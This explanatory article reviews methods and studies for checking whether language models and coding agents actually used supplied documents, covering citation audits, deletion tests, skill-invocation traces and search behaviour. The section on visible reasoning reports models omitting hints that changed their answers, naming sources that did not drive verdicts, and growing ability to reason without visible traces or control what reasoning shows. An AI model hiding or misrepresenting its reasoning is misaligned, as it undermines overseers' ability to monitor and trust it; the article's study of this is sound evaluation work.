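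| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The last two columns are the most useful for someone reading citations. The four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as claims from the passages, so readers could hardly use a citation to tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

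The figures in the first column depend on how far the researchers moved the date, which here was 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, which are more plausible, the rate was 4.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. The smaller changes are a better guide to ordinary use, since a model should reject a date that is 150 years too early for a film. All six models are small by current standards, and although the rate rose with size in the Qwen family, that trend may not continue up to today's leading models.

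Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer can't detect when the model answered from memory. That is true of ordinary documents, which usually match what the model remembers, but their experiment doesn't really show it. They had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a competent checker should have caught them. Their automatic checkers, small models trained to judge whether one text implies another, did no better than chance, which is a reason to distrust those particular checkers.

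### Auditing a sample of citations

An auditor can check all three properties on a sample if they can rerun the model. They should choose answers at random and check every citation in each one, since faults tend to cluster. Fifty citations are enough to find a serious problem but not to measure it closely. If five of the fifty fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 21 percent.

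1. *Locate.* Open the source and find the passage. If the source doesn't exist, the model or the software around it invented the reference. If a web page has disappeared, an archived copy may show that the reference was once good.
2. *Compare.* Check that the passage supports the exact claim, including its numbers, dates and qualifications. A match of topic isn't enough, because a model can cite the right page and take the wrong value from it. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, gave nine models only the pages needed to answer questions about charts, tables and complex layouts, and the best was 81.7 percent accurate.
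3. *Delete and ask again.* Remove the cited passage, keep everything else the same, and rerun the question several times. Rerun it several times with the passage in place as well, to see how much the answer varies anyway.

The third step is worth doing only for citations that passed the second. Suppose an answer states that customers have 45 days to return a product, and cites a passage from the returns policy that confirms it. The possible results after deletion are these:

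| Answer after deletion | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A different period, or a reply that the documents don't give one | The original answer depended on the passage |
| 45 days, citing another passage that gives the same period | The evidence was duplicated, so the auditor should delete that passage too and repeat |
| 45 days, citing a passage that doesn't give the period | The new citation is wrong, and if no remaining passage gives the period, the model supplied it from memory or guessed |
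| 45 days, with no citation and no other passage giving the period | The model can produce the answer without the document, but may still have used the document the first time |

Auditors are most likely to misread the last result. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims whose value Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. When they altered the passages, the model gave the false value in 191 of those cases. An auditor who had only deleted the passages might have concluded that all 220 claims came from memory, and would have been wrong about most of them. To tell whether the model used the passage, the auditor has to change the 45 days to another number instead of removing it.

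The auditor should also compare the value each answer states and ignore changes in wording, because removing a passage can easily lead a model to rephrase an answer without changing its content. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removed retrieved passages one at a time for a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the cited passages had only a weak effect, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. But the paper's score is based mostly on how many words change, and its threshold is set so that about half the passages count as influential for any question.

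### The model's visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Like citations, this reasoning can name the wrong source or omit the right one, so a mention of a document does not prove that the model used it.

The omissions are better documented. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are old now, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the eleven newer ones they tested. A hint is in effect a very short supplied document, so reasoning that never mentions a document is weak evidence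 that the model ignored it.

The opposite error, naming a source that didn't matter, is harder to establish. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority that governed each decision. They then changed the authority but kept the facts the same. For example, they might ask whether the facts violated Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture, instead of Article 8, which protects private life. The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of cases. Their verdicts changed in 30 to 77 percent of cases on two sets of court decisions and in 43 to 50 percent on a set of contracts.

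These figures look worse than they are. The same facts can violate both articles or neither, in which case a careful judge would give the same verdict twice. In a fourth test, the verdict changed at most 22 percent of the time, but the researchers had only replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and a lawyer could reasonably have reached the same conclusion from the unchanged text around it. The study does support the more modest point that, because the prompt told the models to name an authority, naming one shows mainly that they followed instructions.

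Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Looking up a refund period in a policy is much easier than the problems in such tests, so a current model may need no written steps for it.

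### Asking the model whether it used the document

Asking the model "Did you use the document?" is one of the weakest checks, though it is the most natural. The model generates its reply as new text from the conversation so far. If the conversation contains both the document and the answer, the model can reply yes because the two agree, whether or not the document affected the answer. This amounts to checking whether the document supports the answer, using a judge that may be biased toward its own output.

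Suppose a model, when asked whether it used a document, answers yes 95 percent of the time if it did and 90 percent of the time if it didn't (these rates are invented). If the probability that it used the document was 50 percent before the question, a yes raises it only to 51 percent. A no isn't reliable either, because the question suggests that the user has doubts, and the model may apologise for a mistake it didn't make.

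Asking for the exact sentence that supports the answer is more useful, because the user can look it up. If the sentence isn't in the document, the user has found a false citation. If it is there, the model may still have looked for it only because the user asked. With an agent, the log can show whether the agent opened the file before the first answer or only after the follow-up question.

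## Checking the log for whether the document was opened

An agent opens a file by issuing a command, and the software that runs the agent logs the command and its output. If the log contains no command that returned text from the manual, and the manual didn't reach the context some other way, the agent wrote its answer without it. Finding such a command is weaker evidence that the agent used the manual, because an agent can open a file and still ignore it when writing the answer.

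### How an agent comes to open a document

Skills make the decision to open a document easy to see, because the agent starts with only the skills' names and descriptions. If it judges a description to match the task, it requests the full instructions, and it may then open other files that come with the skill. Loading instructions only when they are needed saves a lot of space. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 skills averaging 1,810 tokens each, so loading them all would take about 150,000 tokens.

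In an example from *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to make a web server read the headers sent with each request. One of the available skills is named "Request header reading" and has a three-sentence description that ends "Use when a server needs to access header values." The agent has to judge from the name and description whether the rest is worth loading. It hasn't seen the instructions, so a skill with excellent instructions may stay unopened because its description is vague. Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which 26.4 percent of skills sampled from public code had no description at all.

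Much the same problem arises with a folder of documents, where the model sees file names instead of descriptions. It also arises with a web search, where the model sees titles and preview lines and may answer without opening a page.

Checking a trace requires a rule for what counts as opening a document. Lee and colleagues count a skill as opened when a tool call returns text from its main file to the agent or to a helper agent it started. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in the open-source OpenCode, this is normally a call to a dedicated skill tool. In OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent Pi, it is an ordinary file read or shell command that names the file. Reading part of the file is enough, but a call that returns an error doesn't count.

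Announcing a document doesn't count as opening it either. In the run described earlier, the agent announced three skills but loaded only one, so a checker who searched its messages for skill names would have counted two that it never opened.

A log check can also easily miss openings that did happen. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, extracted events from four log formats. One family of agents edited files through shell commands, so the file names appeared only in the text of each command. If the researchers had not parsed that text, they would have recorded no documentation activity for those agents. A rate of zero is therefore a reason to check a few traces by hand.

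### Vercel's test of an unopened skill

The best-known test of whether agents open documentation comes from Vercel, the company that develops Next.js. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published in January 2026, describes tasks that use programming interfaces new in Next.js 16, such as `connection()` and `forbidden()`. The models' training data did not include these interfaces, so an agent working from memory would tend to write code for an older version.

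Vercel ran the tasks in four set-ups, giving the agent no documentation, the documentation packaged as a skill, the skill plus an instruction in the context file to use it, or an index of the documentation in the context file.

| Set-up | Code builds | Passes style checks | Passes tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
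| Skill with instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in the context file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The instruction raised the share of cases in which the agent opened the available skill from 44 percent to over 95 percent.

The trace suggests that adding the documentation didn't change the pass rate because the agent often didn't open it. Someone who saw only the pass rates might have concluded that the documentation was no good. But failing to open it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent did open the skill in the other 44 percent of cases. If opening it had helped as much as it did in the third set-up, the overall pass rate should have reached about 65 percent. Perhaps the agent mostly opened the skill for tasks it would have passed anyway. Vercel could check by comparing the runs in which the agent opened the skill with those in which it didn't, but it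 doesn't report this comparison.

The missing improvement may also be chance, because the test was probably small. Vercel doesn't state the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 19, with overall passes of 10, 10, 15 and 19. If there were 19 tasks, the missing improvement is about two tasks. The drop in the test column from 63 to 58 percent, which Vercel suggests could mean that an unused skill distracts the agent, would be one task. The rise from 10 passes to 19 is much harder to explain by chance. The 56 percent doesn't match a whole number out of 19, so it may count repeated runs or come from an earlier version of the tests, which Vercel rebuilt after finding ambiguous prompts.

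Vercel has a commercial interest in agents that write good Next.js code, and its article ends with a command that installs its own solution. But the company also runs a directory of skills and had expected the skill to perform better, so the result doesn't obviously favour its business.

Small changes to the instruction affected the results. When the instruction was "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, followed its patterns and missed details of the project. It did better when told to explore the project before invoking the skill. In a caching task, the agent wrote a correct page under the first wording but missed a required change to a configuration file. Under the second, it got both right. It consulted the documentation both times, so both runs would have passed a check that looked only at whether it had opened the skill. Vercel gives only one example task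 and no separate pass rates for each wording, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The context file behind Vercel's perfect score contained an 8-kilobyte index of where to find each page, not the pages themselves, so the agent still had to decide to open them. Vercel's explanation, that the information was already there and the agent had no decision to make, is therefore not quite right. Compared with the bare skill, the file replaced one short description with a detailed index and added an instruction to prefer retrieval to what the model learned in training. The test changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Vercel doesn't report how often agents opened the pages in the index, which a trace would show.

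Newer models do much better on these tasks. In tests from autumn 2026 on the public Next.js results page, five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, passed every task without the context file. Claude Sonnet 5 still improved from 82 to 100 percent with the file. But these scores don't show that newer models are more likely to open documentation. A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeded on half its attempts at each task would score about 94 percent. Some newer models may also have learned the interfaces in training. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the five, has a training cutoff of June 2026, months after Vercel's test.

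According to its March 2026 release notes, Next.js 16.2 adds a context file to new projects by default because agents often don't recognise when to search the documentation. The file is a short instruction to read the relevant page before writing code, so it still depends on the agent opening that page.

### Which agents open documents, and when

Gao and colleagues compared models, which Vercel's article doesn't do, and found large differences between them. They gave agents their 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each agent carried out 40 audits, covering 120 known flaws in total, once with the skills available and once without. The researchers didn't tell the agents to use the skills.

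| Model and agent software | Audits in which it opened a skill | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
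| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

GPT-5.5 opened skills in every audit, and in one case it opened several, each when it reached the relevant code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none, although it ran in the same software with the same skills. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's capability is the main factor.

Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit that explanation. Without skills it found more flaws than any model except GPT-5.5, yet it never opened a skill, while the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash opened one in a third of its audits. The models seem to differ here in disposition rather than capability. Opus 4.8 may have skipped the skills because a general checklist seemed unnecessary, though GPT-5.5 was stronger still and found 18 more flaws with the skills than without. The agent software could also be partly responsible. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 only in Claude Code, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro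 also opened no skills, and they didn't test GPT-5.5 there.

The traces also help in interpreting the last two columns. In the three set-ups where the agent opened no skill, the number of flaws found still changed by two or three between conditions. The contents of the skills can't have caused this, so it gives a rough idea of how much the score varies without them. Gemini's gain of three is within that range. GLM-5.1 opened a skill in only three audits, and its gain of five is not far above the range. Only GPT-5.5's gain is clearly larger.

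Gao and Chen found that coding agents rarely turned to documentation first when something went wrong. They studied 557 real sessions in which agents worked on developers' own projects, and found 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors. Reading documentation was the agent's first recovery step after 109 of these failures, or 5.4 percent. Agents read the code in 31 percent of cases, tried the same thing again in 20 percent, edited something straight away in 15 percent and searched the code in 12 percent. They asked the user nine times. In most of the remaining cases, they took no recovery step within the period studied.

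The agents weren't necessarily wrong to skip the documentation in the other 95 percent of failures. Nobody judged whether a document would have helped, and a mistyped command usually just needs retyping. The researchers could see only files in the project, so they didn't count an agent that looked up an error on a website as having read documentation. Reading documentation led to a fix in 7 of the 11 cases where the outcome was known, compared with 48 of 192 for simply trying again, but 11 cases are too few to show whether it works better.

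About 63 percent of the times agents consulted a document, they did so on their own initiative during ordinary work, and about 10 percent of the time they did so after a failure. They mostly consulted text written for agents or by them. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md made up 34 percent of consultations and the agents' own working notes 24 percent, while reference pages for programming interfaces made up 2 percent. Many projects may contain few such pages, so the last figure doesn't show that agents avoid them. Still, these sessions give little reason to expect that an agent will find a troubleshooting guide in a project when something breaks. Agents read, searched or wrote a document 3,033 times, and 11 of those involved troubleshooting documents.

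### Measuring how often an agent opens a document

The same agent may open a skill on one run and not on the next, so a single trace is not enough to measure the invocation rate, the proportion of identical trials in which the agent opens the relevant skill. *Skill Roulette* describes a plan to measure this rate on a large scale. It is a registered report, meaning that the researchers set out their method before collecting data, and the November 2026 version has no results. They plan to run 20,400 trials with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi.

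In the basic version of the experiment, the agent gets a fresh copy of a small web server, one task and four skills. One skill clearly matches the task and the other three don't. The agent gets no instruction to use skills. The researchers check the trace for a call that returned the matching skill's text. Because they wrote the task and the skill to fit each other, they already know the agent should open it. With real work, somebody has to judge whether the agent should have opened a skill, since the trace shows only whether it did.

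Before the main trials, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must open the right skill in 60 trials out of 60 for each of the four tasks. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of a perfect run is *p* multiplied by itself 60 times. For a rate of 95 percent, this is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A model with a rate of 95 percent or less would therefore produce a perfect run less than 5 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standard, 60 openings without a miss put the rate above 95 percent. To find the number of trials needed, set 0.95 to the power *n* equal to 0.05:

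n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So 59 trials would be enough, and Lee and colleagues use 60.

By the same calculation, ten openings in ten trials show only that the rate is above 74 percent, and showing that it is above 99 percent takes 299 trials without a miss. A single miss in 60 trials lowers the lower bound from 95 to about 92 percent. The test is cheap, at least for small tasks. In a pilot, a session with Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code cost about 15 cents, so 60 trials would cost about nine dollars.

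If a developer keeps rewording and retesting a failing skill until it passes, the pass may be due to luck. Lee and colleagues therefore run 60 new trials after the final wording passes, use those for their comparisons, and also report the failed attempts.

A high rate matters more when a job needs several skills. Suppose an agent has to open four, the probability of opening each is 0.6, and the decisions are independent. The chance that it opens all four is then

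0.6⁴ = 0.1296

or about 13 percent. For a 95 percent chance of opening all four, each would need a rate of about 98.7 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent that has opened one skill in a session may be more likely to open the next. If it always opened either all four or none, the chance of it opening all four would be 60 percent. An agent might also notice partway through that it needs a skill it skipped. The planned trials include requests that combine all four tasks, so they will directly measure how often an agent opens all four skills.

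The rest of the study will vary one thing at a time, such as the wording of the description, the number of other skills (up to 139) or an instruction not to use skills if the agent can manage without them. These comparisons have only ten trials per condition, so a difference is statistically significant only if the two rates are at least 40 percentage points apart, and the study could easily miss moderate effects. The rates will also be specific to one small artificial project, so anyone who needs a rate for their own documents will have to measure it on their own tasks.

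### Chatbots that can search but do not

A chatbot with a web search tool can similarly search or answer without searching, and users rarely see which it did. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity, about the attack. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and stated that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity answered that he remained president "as of late 2025" and that contrary reports probably came from misinformation.

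Wired called this expected behaviour because that version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools". Searches are slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need one, and they don't publish how it works.

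A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a more specific explanation, saying that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which led the system to use less computation on it and could have left the answer based on old data. If so, the problem began with the software that sorts the questions, and using a model that usually looks things up would have helped little.

The Tow Center's diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from comparing two answers, without the logs. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, reported that the error was gone within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand. ChatGPT may in fact have searched that morning and found nothing useful. That seems less likely, since Claude and Gemini got the story right at about the same time, although their search indexes may differ from ChatGPT's.

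Asking a question once on each date can't show that anything changed in between. If ChatGPT searched for a random half of such questions, it would fail the first time and succeed the second a quarter of the time, even with no change. Asking the question 20 times on each date would have given two rates to compare.

A larger study found that chatbots answered most questions about the day's news correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories from 14 days in February 2026, usually within a day of each story's publication. Accuracy ranged from 69 percent for the older GPT-4o mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. It was about 16 percentage points lower in a one-day trial where the chatbots had to write their own answers. These models are now at least a generation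 behind the current ones.

Search was available throughout, and the study doesn't report how often each model chose not to use it, but the results give a rough upper limit. On questions about the US and Canada, Grok 4 answered 97 percent correctly with search and 51 percent with search switched off. If it also got 51 percent right on the questions it didn't search for, it skipped the search on at most about 6 percent of questions. The same calculation for GPT-5, with 89 and 58 percent, gives about 26 percent. The true limits could be higher, since a model may skip the search mainly when it already knows the answer.

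The test also encouraged the models to search, because each question stated the current date and the prompt asked for sources. Someone who asks a chatbot in passing why the US captured Maduro doesn't give the date or ask for sources. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, where the instructions may differ from those in the consumer apps, which themselves vary. The published prompt for Grok encouraged wide searches of posts on X, while the one for the Claude app told the model to give its most recent knowledge, warn that it might be out of date and point the user to the search tool.

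Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 errors by cause. All three models assigned the same cause to only 54.5 percent of the errors, so the share for each cause is approximate.

| Cause of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant content, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave a badly formatted answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence it found with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
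| Other | 11.1% |

The first category is the closest to the Maduro case, but it combines failing to search with searching and finding nothing, and only a log could separate the two. The second category shows why a checker should look at which page the model opened as well as whether it searched. When asked how many viewers the television drama *Dawson's Creek* had on average, Grok 4 took the figures for each season from Wikipedia, calculated 4.95 million and answered five million, but the BBC article gave about six million. Something similar happened often with questions in Hindi, where accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources sometimes gave different figures.

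### What the log leaves out

When software loads a context file automatically, the trace contains no command to read it, nor does it for a pasted document or a passage that a retrieval system inserts. Someone who checks only for file reads might therefore conclude that an agent was never given instructions that were in its context. Gao and Chen could see automatically loaded files only when an agent later reopened or edited them, so they treat their counts as a lower limit on what the agents had in context. This gap matters because context files are common. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md by early 2026, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

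The solution is to save the complete input that the software sends to the model, as well as the list of commands. Lee and colleagues plan to do this when they test instructions placed in different parts of the context. They will compare the first request to the model with and without the added instruction to confirm that nothing else differs.

Even an unopened skill may influence an agent, because its name and description are in the context. Gao and colleagues compared how agents worked with and without skills available, using one measure based on the text of each run and another based on the mix of actions. They found a statistically significant change in six of the seven set-ups, including two in which the agent never opened a skill. Perhaps the list of 83 skill descriptions about types of security flaw alone changed what the agents looked for. But with two measures for each of seven set-ups,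 one of the results could easily be a false positive. *Skill Roulette* checks for this influence directly by comparing how often an agent runs a project's tests with and without a skill for doing so available, whether or not it opens the skill.

A file may make no difference even if the agent opens it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10 percent of the cases where they had skills. Often the guidance was reasonable, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition. The trace of such a run looks fine because the agent opened the right file at the right time.

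An agent's next few steps are weak evidence of whether it used a document it opened. Gao and Chen found that agents edited code within three steps of consulting a document 23 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent at other points in the same sessions. After adjusting for the stage of the work, they found that edits were somewhat more likely after a consultation, but they consider the question unresolved. An agent may also apply what it read 50 steps later, and looking only at the next few steps would miss that use.

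If the log shows that an agent first opened the manual after its last edit to the code, and the manual's text hadn't reached the context in any other way, the manual can't have influenced the code. If the agent opened the manual before writing the code, finding out whether it made a difference requires running the task again without it.

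## Removing the document and comparing the answers

Anyone who can rerun a model can ask it the same questions with and without the document and compare the scores. The difference shows how much the document helped, but not how much it could have helped. A gain of 10 points is good if the document could have added 12 and poor if it could have added 40. To find out which, the evaluator also has to ask the questions with oracle evidence, the exact passages that each answer requires.

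### The four-condition test

Xia combines these runs in a test with four conditions:

1. *No evidence.* The model sees only the question.
2. *Full context.* The model gets the whole text, with the necessary passages somewhere in it.
3. *Retrieved evidence.* The model gets the passages that a search picked.
4. *Oracle evidence.* The model gets only the necessary passages.

The questions, model, instructions and scoring stay the same in every condition. Someone who pastes in a whole manual, with no search step, needs only three of the conditions. A developer can test a coding agent similarly by running it with and without its context file.

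Let S_no be the score with no evidence, S_oracle the score with oracle evidence, and S_c the score in the condition of interest, either full context or retrieved evidence. The share of the possible gain that the model recovers is

recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

A share of 0 means the document added nothing, and a share of 1 means it helped as much as the exact passages would have. The share is meaningful only if S_oracle is greater than S_no, because otherwise even the exact passages don't raise the score and there is no gain to recover.

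Consider two imaginary systems that score the same with the document and the same with oracle evidence:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| With the document | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Oracle evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recovered share | 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5% | 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% |

Accuracy with the document is 0.60 for both systems, so it does not show the difference between them. Neither does retrieval recall, the proportion of necessary passages that the search finds. It measures the search before the model reads anything, so two systems with the same search engine have the same recall. Citation overlap, which compares the passages a model cites with the necessary ones, could also be equal for both systems, because System B can cite the right passages for answers it could have given without the document.

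The plain gain over no evidence separates these two systems, but it doesn't separate the two in another of Xia's examples. Both gain 0.30 from the document, although the exact passages would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other. The first therefore recovers 75 percent of its possible gain and the second 37.5 percent.

The recovered share is less stable when the model already answers many questions correctly without the document. Suppose each score comes from 100 questions, and the model gets five more right by luck in the run with the document. System A's share rises from 62.5 to 69 percent, but System B's rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. An evaluator of such a model therefore needs more questions and should publish the three scores next to the share.

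### Results for five open models

Xia ran the test on five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, collecting 18,000 answers. One set of questions used artificial documents, so the models could not know the answers from training. The other two sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, contain questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The search picked three passages by matching words. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

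The table gives the recovered share for the full text and for the retrieved passages.

| Model | Artificial: full | Artificial: retrieved | HotpotQA: full | HotpotQA: retrieved | 2Wiki: full | 2Wiki: retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 98% | 91% | 64% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 99% | 79% | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Gemma3-12B | 52% | 84% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 76% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 37% | 25% |
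| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 63% | 100% | 81% | 54% | 60% | 31% |

On the artificial documents, the models did much better with three retrieved passages than with the full text. They could evidently use the evidence when it was in a short text, but often failed to when it was in a long one, and failed more often as the text grew longer. On the Wikipedia questions, the models did better with the full text, probably because the search often missed a passage needed for the answer, while the full text always contained it.

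Better search narrowed this gap but did not close it. Xia repeated the test for three of the models with stronger search methods that returned 16 passages. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B's share rose from 64 percent to 74 or 76 percent, depending on the method, which was still below the 91 percent it recovered with the full text.

The HotpotQA results also show that accuracy can overstate how much a document helped. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.73 with the full text and 0.24 with no text, so memory or guesswork could account for about a third of its score.

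These shares are rougher than the table suggests. Xia calculated them for small groups of similar questions, dropped every group in which the model did not score higher with oracle evidence than with no evidence, and averaged the rest. On HotpotQA this removed 8 to 10 of the 38 groups, which had about five questions each. For the three models with a published breakdown, all the dropped groups contained comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, and a model can guess many of those. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this filter, because all five models also had higher raw scores with the full text across all the Wikipedia questions.

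The score with oracle evidence isn't a strict upper limit either. On the artificial documents, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.98 with the retrieved passages and 0.90 with exactly the necessary ones, perhaps because the surrounding text helped. Xia caps shares at 100 percent before averaging them, which keeps the table readable but hides such cases.

### Small models

The results for small models look far worse. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested four compressed models with up to 7 billion parameters on 756 questions. Pandey first asked the questions without any passages and sorted each model's questions into those it answered correctly ("known") and the rest ("unknown"). The models then answered again, once with passages from an ordinary search and once with a list of passages whose first entry contained the answer.

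| Model | Unknown: right with answer passage | Known: still right with ordinary search | Known: still right with answer passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0% | 0% | 0% (only 11 known questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

When given passages that contained the answer, the models still missed 85 to 100 percent of the questions they couldn't answer without them. With the same passages, they also got wrong 42 to 100 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. In a smaller trial with ordinary search, telling Qwen2.5-3B that it could ignore unhelpful passages made little difference. It got 12.5 percent right with this instruction and 12 percent without it, compared with 19.5 percent when it had no passages.

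Pandey concludes that small models mostly ignore what they retrieve, because in 61 to 100 percent of the failures the model's answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. But Pandey counts any passage that contains the correct answer as a string of text as an "answer passage". A passage about Danish football that mentioned Denmark would qualify for the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. In one of the listed failures, Qwen2.5-3B replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*. If the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote the music, that reply was correct.

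Also, only the bare answer counts as correct, so a full sentence naming Canberra as the capital of Australia is marked wrong. Accepting such sentences would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6 percent to about 21 percent.

Xia's results for a slightly larger model suggest that the passages and scoring matter a lot. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.28 on HotpotQA without evidence and 0.76 with passages that annotators had marked as necessary. Pandey tested the same model only with ordinary search, on different questions, and its accuracy fell from 24 percent to about 17 percent. Pandey's figures therefore don't show that models of this size can't use a document.

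Sorting the questions by the first answer also exaggerates the damage. Known questions start at 100 percent and can only lose, so some of the loss would probably appear after any change to the prompt. The overall change is a fairer measure. Qwen2.5-7B knew 18.5 percent of the questions, so with ordinary search its accuracy changed by

(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) ≈ −3 percentage points

where 8.0 is the percentage of unknown questions it gained and 51.2 the percentage of known ones it lost. With the answer passage, the same calculation gives a gain of about 4 points.

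Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They asked 11 models, from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, 1,500 questions with and without retrieved passages. For every model, the answer with passages was at least as good as the answer without them in more than 80 percent of comparisons. They call this proportion the no-degradation rate.

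The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a question that the model gets wrong both with and without the passages counts as no degradation. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5 percent of questions correctly without the passages. With them, it got 51.2 percent of those wrong, which is 9.5 percent of all questions. Its no-degradation rate would therefore be about 90 percent, even though it lost about half of its right answers. Larger models have more right answers to lose, which helps explain why Cao and colleagues found that they sometimes had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. Anyone adding a document to a working system should therefore also count how many previously right answers become wrong.

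### Stronger models with the right pages

Sourati and colleagues used similar conditions in VELD-QA to test nine models, some of them recent, on questions about real PDFs. The models answered with no pages, only the pages containing the answer, three pages picked by a search, or the whole PDF. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the recovered share for the three retrieved pages is calculated from them using the formula.

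| Model | Question only | Necessary pages only | Three retrieved pages | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 39.1% | 37.1% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 87% |
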